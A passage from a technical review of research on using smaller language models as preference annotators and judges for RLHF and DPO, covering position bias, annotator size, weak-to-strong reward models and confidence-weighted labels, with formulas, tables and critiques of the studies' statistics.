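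Position bias could account for most of XS's low agreement. If an annotator's averaged label is right only half the time when it chooses the same position in both orders, those pairs contribute 28 points of XS's agreement (half of 56%). The other 34.7 points must come from the remaining 44% of pairs, so XS would have been right on 79% of them. The same calculation gives 80% for S and 84% for L. If the assumption is roughly correct, XS was nearly as good as S at choosing between summaries when the order did not determine its answer.

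Newer models still have this bias, but a model's size doesn't reliably predict how strong the bias is. Norman and colleagues measured how far 21 models' choices on MT-Bench departed from an even split between the two positions. Qwen 3 8B had the largest departure, at 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash departed by 12.5 points and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.2, but GPT-5.4-mini departed by only 1.3 points and the full GPT-5.4 by 8.3. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when asked the same question again, so repeating a query in the same order would not have exposed its bias.

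The effect of order also depends on the material being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, departed by only 4 points on MT-Bench. On a collection of summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which the order affected the model's choice. Haiku picked the second summary both times in 794 of these cases and the first both times in one. PaLM 2 S and XS also favoured the second position on summaries.

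Reasoning before answering often reduces position bias. In multiple-choice tests in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), moving the correct answer changed Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by up to 15.3 points when it answered immediately and 5.1 points when it reasoned first. Those tests did not involve preference pairs, and PaLM 2 XS chose the same position on 56% of pairs even after writing an explanation.

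### What the smaller annotator cost the policy

Replacing L with XS lowered agreement by 15 points, but it lowered the policy's win rate over the baseline by only 3 points, from 71% to 68%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7% of such experiments (p = 0.07), which is above the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

The policies may have differed even though the gap was not statistically significant. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 6 points for the true gap. L's policy was 21 points above an even split, so using the XS annotator may have reduced that gain by anything from nothing to more than a quarter. The length-corrected win rates were both 59%, which suggests a small reduction, but these estimates also have errors.

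Comparing each policy with a weak baseline can also hide differences between the policies. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in the prompt given to L. The policies beat the baseline 63% and 67% of the time, but evaluators who saw summaries from both preferred the second policy's 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues reported no direct comparison between the policies trained on L and XS labels, so the 3-point gap between them might hide a similar preference.

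Still, several mechanisms could make a large drop in agreement relatively harmless. The first is soft labels, since averaging over both orders pulls a label towards 0.5 when the annotator chooses by position. A label of 0.51 for the wrong summary counts as a complete mistake in the agreement rate but has almost no effect in training. XS could therefore have low agreement without having supplied many strongly misleading labels.

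Training the reward model also averages out some of the remaining errors. The reward model trained on XS labels matched human choices on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on L labels. This 8-point gap is smaller than the 15-point gap between the labels themselves. The XS reward model also appears to have been more accurate than the labels it was trained on, although Lee and colleagues measured the two figures on different sets of pairs.

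Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels also suggest some tolerance for error. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained policies with 770 million parameters on summaries and helpful dialogue. They used a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the gold evaluator and altered its labels to produce a chosen error rate. Below 30% errors, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, training improved on the baseline. XS disagreed with people on 37% of pairs, which would be below the range where the win rate fell fastest if every disagreement were an error. But none of the kinds of error they tested consistently favoured a feature such as length, so their results may not hold for a biased annotator.

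Agreement is also an imperfect measure of how useful labels are for training. The two prompts that led to a 59% preference for one policy over the other differed by only 2 points in agreement, 76.1% against 78.0%. The reward model behind the worse policy was more accurate on held-out human choices, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found the same weak connection in a synthetic setting, where reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. A drop in agreement can therefore harm the policy less than a much smaller drop does in another case, so testing the annotator's labels does not replace training a policy on them.

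*RLTHF* (2025) later reported a result similar to Google's on the same Reddit data. Policies trained with DPO beat their baseline 59.2% of the time with labels from GPT-4o and 56.4% with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either annotator, so this comparison, too, can only rank them by size.

### Scoring responses directly

Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model and used PaLM 2 XS as a live judge, a method they call direct RLAIF, or d-RLAIF. The judge sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10. The training code does not simply take the most likely rating. It multiplies each possible rating by the probability that the judge gives it and adds up the results:

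$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $P(i \mid x,y)$ is the probability of rating $i$, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 6, 7 and 8, the score is 7.1. Another response might also get 7 as its most likely rating but score 6.8, and the policy can learn from this difference. The code then converts the score to a scale from −1 to 1 and uses it as the reward.

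Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. They preferred them to summaries from the policy trained through a reward model on XS labels 60% of the time, or an estimated 56% at equal length. On helpfulness, where the judge and the initial policy were exactly the same model, the win rate over the baseline was 66%. So a small model used as a live judge did about as well as L did through a reward model, although Lee and colleagues did not compare those two policies directly.

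Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring helped because it avoided the information loss of training a reward model, and because the judge could not become outdated as the policy changed. Scoring single responses instead of comparing pairs may also have helped. With only one response to read, XS could not favour the second position, a bias that had affected more than half of its pairwise choices. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that AI annotators' scores consistently agreed with people more than their pairwise preferences did. The Google experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

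### Online AI feedback

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later Google DeepMind study, varied the size of a judge that compared pairs of responses during training. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge chooses between them, and a DPO update follows immediately. As in Lee and colleagues' work, the judge reads each pair in both orders. The policy was again PaLM 2 XS, and the main size test again used Reddit summaries. The table gives the policy's win rate against the baseline and three other policies, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro. Offline DPO and RLHF used human labels collected in advance, while RLAIF used a reward model trained on L's labels.

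| Judge | Against baseline | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

Annotator size mattered much more here than in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The policy trained with XS comfortably beat the baseline but lost to offline DPO, while the policy trained with L easily beat offline DPO. Gemini Pro agreed with people on only 69% of summary pairs, so its percentages should be read with some caution, but human raters' scores support the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave 3.41 to the policy trained with XS and 3.95 to the one trained with L, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

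The reward model may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Lee and colleagues used both L's and XS's labels to train a reward model of XS size, which may have limited how much the policy benefited from L's better labels. With a live judge, L judges every new pair directly. In a related test, Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with the RLAIF reward model in place of the L judge, and the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one trained by L directly. Length may also explain part of the contrast, since online feedback produced much longer responses. Among responses of similar length, however, the policy trained with L still received higher human scores than the offline DPO, RLAIF and RLHF policies.

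Guo and colleagues also ran one test with a judge smaller than the policy. They trained PaLM 2 S to give helpful answers, with either XS or L as the judge. In comparisons scored by Gemini Pro, the policy trained with XS beat the baseline 77% of the time and offline DPO 59% of the time. With L, the figures were 92% and 89%. Measured from a 50% win rate, XS provided about 65% of L's advantage over the baseline, but only 24% of its advantage over offline DPO. The smaller judge therefore improved a larger policy, but much less than the larger judge did. The test did not include S as a judge, so it doesn't show how much of that gap would have remained with a judge of the policy's own size.

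## OpenAI's reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues trained large reward models on labels from much smaller ones. In Lee and colleagues' study, by contrast, the reward model was no larger than the smallest annotator. Burns and colleagues used the small annotator as a stand-in for a human supervisor, but their experiment also measures how much accuracy a reward model loses when a small model's labels replace human ones.

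### The experiment

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. OpenAI did not give their parameter counts but ranked them by pretraining compute, and the largest had used about ten million times as much as the smallest. The preference pairs came from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

Burns and colleagues split the response pairs in half and trained a small model on the human labels in the first half. This model, the annotator, then scored both responses in every pair of the second half, and the logistic function turned the difference between the scores into a soft label. A larger model, the student, trained on those soft labels for one pass through the data. To find the student's ceiling, they trained another copy of the larger model on human labels instead. They then tested all three models on new pairs,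 counting how often each gave the higher score to the response that human raters preferred.

The student nearly always beat its annotator, but only by a small margin on preferences. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap between the annotator and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. All the accuracies fell in a narrow range, from roughly 60% to 72%. For example, if an annotator scored 63% and the ceiling was 70%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to 63.7%.

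The same procedure worked better on other tasks. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the annotator was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered over 40% when the annotator was nearly their own size and almost nothing when it was very small.

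### Two remedies

Burns and colleagues first tried to stop the student from copying its annotator's mistakes. They added a term to the loss, the confidence loss, that rewards the student for sticking to its own verdict. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture of two labels:

$$t = (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat{s}$$

Here $w$ is the annotator's soft label, $\hat{s}$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $\hat{s}$. Suppose the annotator gives the first option a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 the target is 0.65, and with $\alpha$ at 0.75 it is 0.825, which slightly strengthens the student's disagreement. Over the first fifth of training, the researchers raised $\alpha$ from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for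 the others.

On the language tasks, this method raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest annotator and the largest student. But in OpenAI's announcement of the work, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", without explaining why. One plausible reason is that the method helps only if the student's confident answers are better than the annotator's. A large base model can probably classify a film review as positive or negative, but it may not already be able to predict which answer ChatGPT's raters would prefer.

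Burns and colleagues suspected that base models do not represent the comparison between two responses in an easily accessible way. Their second remedy was to train the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the responses that raters had ranked worst, before using any labels. The text did not show which response the raters preferred, but training on it increased the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved the model trained on human labels, and the researchers used that improved model as the ceiling when they measured the gap. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from better writing than its annotator could have produced.

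Stopping training when the student did best on human labels added about 5 points, and the two measures together brought the gap recovered to 30–40%. Burns and colleagues call this kind of early stopping cheating, because it uses labels that are supposed to be unavailable in the experiment. It is legitimate for a developer who uses a small annotator to save money, since they can usually afford a few hundred human labels to decide when to stop.

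A third idea, training a chain of models of increasing size on one another's labels, helped in chess but not on preferences.

### How a student can outdo its annotator

A model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from when the errors in those labels are random. If an annotator mislabels 30% of pairs in no detectable pattern, the student can still learn to score the better response higher in every pair. This requires the student to have some internal measure of quality that fits the labels better than anything else it could learn, and pretraining supplies that measure. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves mathematically that weak feedback can draw out this kind of knowledge from a pretrained model.

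However, if the mislabelled pairs share a recognisable pattern, the student can lower its loss further by learning the mistakes. Burns and colleagues showed this on science questions, using simple classifiers that predicted answers from the internal features of a frozen language model. The annotator used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake exactly, and it barely improved on its annotator. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

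The OpenAI researchers also made the weaker model's labels trivial to imitate by including each label in the question. Across the language tasks, the average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Labels from a real small model fall between these extremes. On all the tasks, including preferences, students agreed with their annotators more often than the annotators were right, so they had copied some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the annotator, its accuracy on the ChatGPT pairs rose early in training, then began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete. Apparently the student learned the task first and the annotator's particular errors later. With unlimited labels, it would imitate the annotator perfectly. A developer therefore can't assume that more labels from a small annotator will keep helping, the way more human labels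 with random errors would.

Larger students reproduced fewer of the annotator's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models, which will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may easily be able to predict what a human supervisor would say, including the mistakes.

### Whether accuracy understates the value of weak labels

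Tao and Li dispute the pessimistic reading of these results. They trained policies on a small model's labels and found them about as good as policies trained on human labels. They argue that human preferences are too noisy for accuracy on a human-labelled test set to mean much, and that researchers should evaluate the trained policy's responses instead.

The second half of this objection is sound. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy, and they left open whether their reward models would stay reliable once a policy was trained to maximise the score. The first half is weaker. If each human test label is right with probability $p$ and its errors are random, the earlier formula for agreement between two raters implies that noise shrinks the difference between any two models by the same factor, $2p-1$. If labels are right 83% of the time, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 6.6.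 But the gap recovered is one difference divided by another, so the factor cancels. Random noise makes the models look closer together and the estimate of the gap recovered less precise, but it does not turn a high recovery rate into 10%.

Consistent human errors could inflate the ceiling, which is the accuracy of a large model trained directly on human labels. If ChatGPT's raters tended to favour confident-sounding answers, that model might learn the habit more fully than a small annotator could. Part of its advantage would then come from predicting a human bias, and it would not matter if the student, trained on the small model's labels, failed to recover that part. The size of that part can't be determined from the published results.

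Tao and Li's own measure has a similar weakness, since their main gold evaluator is a learned reward model. When the annotator and the human rater disagreed, the evaluator scored the annotator's choice higher 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li take this as a sign that the small model sometimes judges better than people. The result suggests that many of the human labels were unreliable, but the evaluator still scored the human's choice higher slightly more often, and a nearly even split would also be expected if neither response was clearly better. A learned evaluator may also share the small annotator's biases.

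The two findings are compatible in any case. Lee and colleagues' comparison of annotator sizes showed that a large drop in agreement with people can do little harm to the policy. A reward model can likewise remain a few points less accurate and still train a policy that is hard to tell from the alternative. This is less reassuring for live judges, because Guo and colleagues found that their size mattered a great deal.

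### Follow-up studies in 2025 and 2026

Burns and colleagues drew the annotator's training pairs and the pairs it labelled from the same source, but in practice an annotator often has to label material unlike its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trained 0.5-billion-parameter annotators on pairs about helpfulness, then used them to label pairs about harmlessness for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its method, RAVEN, uses several annotators that differ only in their random starting point and learns during training how much weight to give each one. In GPT-4o's comparisons of the resulting responses, RAVEN's win rate was 33% better than the best alternative's. The most accurate annotator usually ended up with the highest weight, although the policy's training included no correct labels to identify it. Every annotator was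 small, so the gain came from combining them rather than from using a larger one.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from either a 1-billion-parameter Llama annotator or a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen annotator. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives the student's accuracy minus its annotator's, in percentage points, on new pairs from the same dataset. "Anchored" refers to a remedy Le and colleagues propose.

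| Dataset | Llama, plain | Llama, anchored | Qwen, plain | Qwen, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 3.57 | −3.06 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 3.39 | 0.45 | 2.75 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.32 | −0.41 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 3.39 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 5.49 | 0.82 | 2.21 |
| RAIL | 1.03 | 1.44 | −0.51 | 0.00 |

With plain training, the Llama student recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, far above the 10% reported in 2023. A figure above 100% means the student beat the same model trained on human labels. The smaller difference in size can't fully explain the improvement, because Burns and colleagues rarely saw more than 20% even across small differences. The Llama models had already been trained as assistants, which may have made the comparison between responses easier to learn, much as the extra training on ChatGPT conversations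 did. The Qwen student, however, fell below its annotator on three of the six datasets.

The Qwen results also show how unstable the ratio can be. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a gain of 0.82 points counts as recovering about 1,000% of the gap, because the ceiling set using human labels was less than a tenth of a point above the annotator. The gains in points are more informative here.

Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets in its category. Across all students with plain training, accuracy averaged 1.0 point below the ceiling on the dataset they had learned from and 6.4 points below it on the others. Most of the 6.4-point shortfall came from training on a single narrow dataset, although in their title Le and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to weak-to-strong training. Students trained on human labels for the same single dataset still fell 5.2 points short on the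 others, so the weak labels account for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points.

The confidence loss again gave mixed results, beating plain training in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and doing worse in the other six. Anchoring was more reliable. It penalises the student when its internal representation of a response drifts from that of a frozen copy of the original model, on the theory that the original representation contains general knowledge about quality that narrow training can overwrite. The anchored student never did worse than its annotator on the dataset it learned from, though training took about 14% longer. It could still do worse on other datasets. The anchored Qwen student that learned from HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points worse than its annotator on Anthropic Helpful, where plain training had roughly matched the annotator.

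Le and colleagues used these reward models to pick the best of four responses, not to train a policy, and anchoring improved the choices. Picking from four responses exploits a reward model's errors much less than reinforcement learning does, because the policy never adapts to those errors.

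## Annotators of 125 to 500 million parameters trained on human labels

Burns et al. and Le et al. measured how well a reward model learns from a smaller model's labels, but neither group trained a policy with the resulting reward model. Two later studies trained policies using much smaller annotators. Tao and Li, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, used an annotator about a hundredth the size of their largest policy. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) adapted Tao and Li's pipeline to give more weight to labels the annotator was more certain about, using annotators with 125 and 500 million parameters.

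Both groups report that the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on human labels. The evidence for a match is fairly good, at least on the older data they used, but there is much weaker support for the claim that a small model's labels are better than human ones.

### Labelling through the implicit reward

Tao and Li mainly used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers picked the more helpful or harmless of two assistant replies. After removing long examples, Tao and Li had about 100,000 training pairs. They kept the human labels on one half and hid them on the other. Their annotator was OPT-125M, the smallest in a family of open models Meta released in 2022.

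They first trained OPT-125M to imitate the preferred replies in the labelled half and froze a copy of the result. They then trained the model further with DPO on the human labels in the same half. To label a new pair, they used the relation between score and probability on which DPO itself rests:

$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the annotator after DPO and $\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen copy. The score is called an implicit reward because the model doesn't output it directly. Suppose DPO made reply A eight times as probable as before and reply B twice as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scores are 0.21 and 0.07, so A becomes the preferred reply. Only the order of the scores matters, so any positive $\beta$ would give the same label. Because the label is hard, a pair with scores of 0.21 and 0.20 would have counted just as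 much in training.

The policies were larger OPT models. Tao and Li first trained each policy to imitate the replies that the annotator had chosen, then trained it with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected replies. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each policy on the same pairs with the original human labels.

### Policies trained on the two sets of labels

The table gives the average score that a gold evaluator assigned to each policy's responses. Dialogue and summaries had different evaluators, so scores are not comparable between the two tasks.

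| Policy | Dialogue: OPT-125M labels | Dialogue: human labels | Summaries: OPT-125M labels | Summaries: human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 4.84 | 4.63 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 | 3.76 | 3.45 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 | 4.42 | 4.17 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7.90 | 7.19 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.52 | 8.20 | – | – |
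| Gemma, 7 billion | 7.49 | 7.28 | – | – |

The small annotator's labels did better than human labels in all eleven comparisons, but these results are not independent, since they share an annotator and, within each task, an evaluator. The leads are also small compared with the improvement from training on either set of labels. For example, the smallest OPT policy scored about 2.2 on dialogue before this training, and the annotator's labels raised its score by 2.6 points while human labels raised it by 2.4.

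Tao and Li repeated that comparison on five other random splits of the data. The averages were 4.81 for the annotator's labels and 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. With five runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.14. Even if the reported variances are really standard deviations, the difference is only 1.7 standard errors. Each pair of runs shared a split, so the comparison might be somewhat more precise than this. Tao and Li call their conclusions statistically stable, which is reasonable for the claim that the two kinds of label were about equally useful.

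Other checks gave similar results. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored 4.55 with labels from GPT-Neo-125M, another small open model, and 4.87 with labels from Pythia-160M, compared with 4.63 with human labels. A second gold evaluator scored policies trained on OPT-125M labels higher than those trained on human labels at every policy size. A third favored human labels very slightly for the smallest policy and OPT-125M labels for the rest.

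The amount of human labelling could also be much smaller. When only a sixteenth of the data, about 6,000 pairs, kept its human labels, the policy scored 4.31 with the annotator's labels and 4.37 with human ones. A smaller labelled part leaves more pairs for the policy, so by Tao and Li's description the human-label policy that scored 4.37 had trained on about 94,000 human-labelled pairs, while the one that scored 4.63 had trained on 50,000. But nearly twice as many human labels should not have made the policy worse, and the drop of 0.26 is larger than the small annotator's lead of 0.21 in the main experiment. Something other than label quality evidently moved the scores by that much.

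### Where the annotator and the crowd workers disagreed

OPT-125M's labels matched the hidden human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, about as often as PaLM 2 XS had matched people on summaries. To find out why these labels worked so well, Tao and Li trained the 1.3-billion-parameter policy separately on the pairs where OPT-125M's labels matched the crowd workers' and on the pairs where they didn't. As a control, they reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, which gives the same rate of agreement.

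| Labels used for training | Annotator's labels | Human labels with random reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only pairs that match the human label | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only pairs that contradict the human label | 4.01 | 1.53 |

In the bottom row, a policy trained only on labels that contradicted the crowd workers still improved from 2.2 to 4.0. Random contradictions lowered the policy's score below its starting point. The annotator's disagreements with people were therefore very different from random mistakes.

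The annotator and the crowd workers seem to have disagreed mostly on pairs whose replies were of similar quality. Across all pairs, the gold evaluator scored the crowd workers' choices 1.52 points higher on average than the replies they rejected. Where the annotator disagreed with them, the gap was only 0.36 points. GPT-4 sided with the annotator on 46% of those pairs, and the gold evaluator did so on 44.3%. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 about each pair ten times. On average, 84% of its answers agreed with its majority choice where annotator and crowd worker agreed, and 66% where they disagreed. Ten tosses of a fair coin produce an average majority of 62%, so GPT-4 had almost no stable preference on the disputed pairs.

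In one case where OPT-125M and a crowd worker disagreed, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The first reply suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the second asks whether the user means "most nutrients". The crowd worker preferred the second reply. OPT-125M preferred the first, as did the gold evaluator, which scored it 6.82 against 3.25 for the second.

The near-equality of the policies is less surprising because, by the evaluator's standard, human labels were only about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than those of OPT-125M. The two sets of labels differed on 39.4% of pairs. The evaluator agreed with the crowd workers on 55.7% of these, or 21.9% of all pairs, and with OPT-125M on the rest, or 17.5% of all pairs.

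This doesn't explain why the policy trained on the slightly less accurate labels scored higher. The difference may be chance. It may also be that a single small model applies one fairly simple standard throughout, which a policy can learn more easily than the many standards reflected in thousands of crowd workers' choices. If that standard overlaps with something the evaluator rewards, such as length or a confident tone, the policy will score well for reasons unrelated to quality. Length is a plausible cause because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and a longer reply contributes more terms. Neither study compares response lengths, or estimates preferences at equal length as Lee and colleagues did.

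Tao and Li looked for signs that the policy was copying its annotator's errors, as the student models in Burns and colleagues' work had done. For each prompt, they measured how similar each model's response was to the human-preferred reply. These similarity scores correlated more strongly between the two 1.3-billion-parameter policies ($R^2$ of 0.58) than between the policy and its annotator (0.49). This is weak evidence against copying, since two policies that began as the same model would tend to resemble each other whatever labels they received.

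### Weighting each pair by confidence

The implicit reward produces a number for each reply, but Tao and Li kept only the order. Afzali and colleagues use the size of the difference as well. They replace the implicit reward with a score head, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the human-labelled part of the data, which was usually 30%. The annotator scores both replies in each remaining pair. The higher score decides the label, and the difference between the scores, the margin $m$, determines a confidence:

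$$C = 2\,(\sigma(m) - 0.5)$$

With a margin of 0.2, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.55 and the confidence is 0.10. With a margin of 2, $\sigma(m)$ is 0.88 and the confidence is 0.76. Equal scores give a confidence of zero, and very large margins bring it close to 1. The loss for each pair is then simply

$$L_{\text{CW-DPO}} = C \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}$$

so the pair with a margin of 2 has 7.6 times the influence of the pair with a margin of 0.2. The same weight can multiply other preference losses, and Afzali and colleagues tested it with two variants of DPO, called IPO and rDPO.

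If $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the label is right, $C$ in the formula is that probability minus the probability that the label is wrong (0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76). Weighting by $C$ is therefore closely related to the soft labels in Constitutional AI. At the very start of DPO, when the policy and the reference model are identical, weighting a hard label by $C$ changes the policy exactly as much as a soft label of $\sigma(m)$ would. The methods diverge later, because a hard label, weighted or not, keeps training the policy to favor the preferred response more strongly, without limit. Afzali and colleagues compared their formula with three other ways of weighting a pair, which did 2.6 to 4.3 points worse on average. They did not compare it with soft labels, so it is unclear how much confidence weighting adds to the older technique.

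It also depends on the annotator having low confidence where its labels are likely to be wrong. Afzali and colleagues call $C$ well calibrated, but they show only that it lies between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, both replies read "You're welcome", and the annotator sensibly gave a confidence of 0.03. In another, the user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and both replies offer an unidentified download. The annotator contradicted the human label with a confidence of 0.9999.

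### Results with confidence weighting

Afzali and colleagues measured quality by gold reward accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a reward model scores the policy's response after preference training above its response before. A result of 50% means that preference training brought no improvement. Each entry in the table is an average over four policy sizes. OPT-125M labelled the pairs for the OPT policies, and Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled them for the Qwen policies.

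| Policies | Data | Human labels | Annotator, Tao and Li's method | Annotator, confidence weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 to 13 billion | HH-RLHF | 59.9% | 61.2% | 64.8% |
| OPT, 1.3 to 13 billion | Reddit summaries | 55.2% | 50.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 14 billion | HH-RLHF | 67.3% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 14 billion | Reddit summaries | 58.1% | 58.7% | 63.4% |

The advantage over human labels shrank as the Qwen policies grew. On HH-RLHF it was 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion, 4.1 at 7 billion and 1.8 at 14 billion. At 14 billion, Tao and Li's method did slightly better than confidence weighting. The OPT results don't show this decline, but Afzali and colleagues acknowledge that the gains diminish for larger policies. Part of the decline may come from the measure, because a strong starting policy leaves less room for improvement.

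The last two columns differ in weighting and in the type of annotator, with one using the implicit reward and the other a score head. In Afzali and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, OPT-125M matched human labels 63.8% of the time with a score head and only 52.1% with the implicit reward. The score head also took half as long to train. Tao and Li had found the two types equally useful, with policy scores of 4.86 and 4.84, and their implicit-reward labels matched people on 60.6% of pairs. Afzali and colleagues had fewer human labels to train on, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a result so close to guessing. One passage in their paper describes choosing the reply with the higher probability, without dividing by the frozen copy's probability. That shortcut would favour short replies and could explain the result, although an appendix gives the full formula.

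There is a more serious problem if the 52.1% figure describes the labels behind the table, because on HH-RLHF, labels barely better than chance would have trained policies as good as those trained on human labels. Gold reward accuracy would then be a poor measure of label quality, and matching human labels on it would be easy. Tao and Li's experiment has less of this weakness, because randomly reversing labels clearly lowered their scores.

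Differences in the starting policies also complicate the comparison. Each policy first imitates the replies that its own label source preferred, so the "before" model may differ between the columns, and a set of labels could look better only because its starting policy was worse. Some of the starting policies were poor. When asked to summarise a post, one described itself as an assistant that specialises in summaries. Afzali and colleagues partly address this problem by directly comparing two finished Qwen policies with 7 billion parameters. The reward model preferred the confidence-weighted policy's response to the human-label policy's on more than half of the prompts in each of four datasets.

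### The most confident 30%

Confidence weighting came from a simpler experiment, in which Afzali and colleagues kept only the pairs with the largest margins. Each result below is an average over the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, and the two combined.

| Training pairs | OPT-125M for a 1.3-billion policy | Qwen2.5-0.5B for a 7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
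| Most confident 50% | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| All of the annotator's labels | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| All pairs, human labels | 65.7% | 60.4% |

Keeping only the most confident 30% of the small model's labels improved the policy by 3 to 6 points, probably because the discarded pairs were mostly close calls with unreliable labels. But the experiment changed both the pairs and who labelled them. Human labels on the same pairs might have worked just as well, which would suggest training on clear-cut pairs, whoever labels them. The main results have the same limitation, because the human labels were not weighted. A developer could have people label the pairs and use the small model only to weight them, but neither group tried this.

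Weighting is more practical than filtering because it needs no cut-off. The best cut-off varied between datasets, and a developer cannot know it in advance. Afzali and colleagues also report that weighting scored 0.6 to 10.6 points higher than filtering at the better of two cut-offs. This comparison is hard to trust because the same kind of policy scored differently in the filtering runs and the main results. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on human labels for HH-RLHF scored 61.8% in the filtering runs and 71.1% in the main results. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 64.4% and 71.5%. The paper does not explain these differences, which are larger than most of the effects it reports, so comparisons within one set of runs are safer than comparisons between sets.

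### Whether 20% of the human labels beat all of them

Afzali and colleagues claim that confidence weighting with 20% of the human labels outperforms ordinary DPO with 100%, by 70.3% to 69.7%. They trained each policy only once, citing the cost of computing, so how much the scores would vary between training runs is unknown. For their largest policies, they divided the test prompts into three groups, and the standard deviation between groups was mostly 1 to 5 points. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the average of three groups has a standard error of 1.7 points, nearly three times the claimed difference, so the result shows at most that the two methods perform about equally.

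With 30% of the human labels, confidence weighting beat DPO on the full set in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 12.3 points. The exception was the combined HH-RLHF data with a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy, where DPO did better, 71.9% to 69.9%.

A team that can afford human labels for only a fifth of its pairs, for example, can train the policy on those pairs directly or use them to train a small annotator that labels the rest. Afzali and colleagues compared the two options at several budgets, and using the annotator worked better every time. The annotator needed few human labels. OPT-125M's average agreement with people rose from 60.4% when it trained on a tenth of the data to 64.8% with three tenths, but only to 64.9% with half.

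### Reward models as the measure of quality

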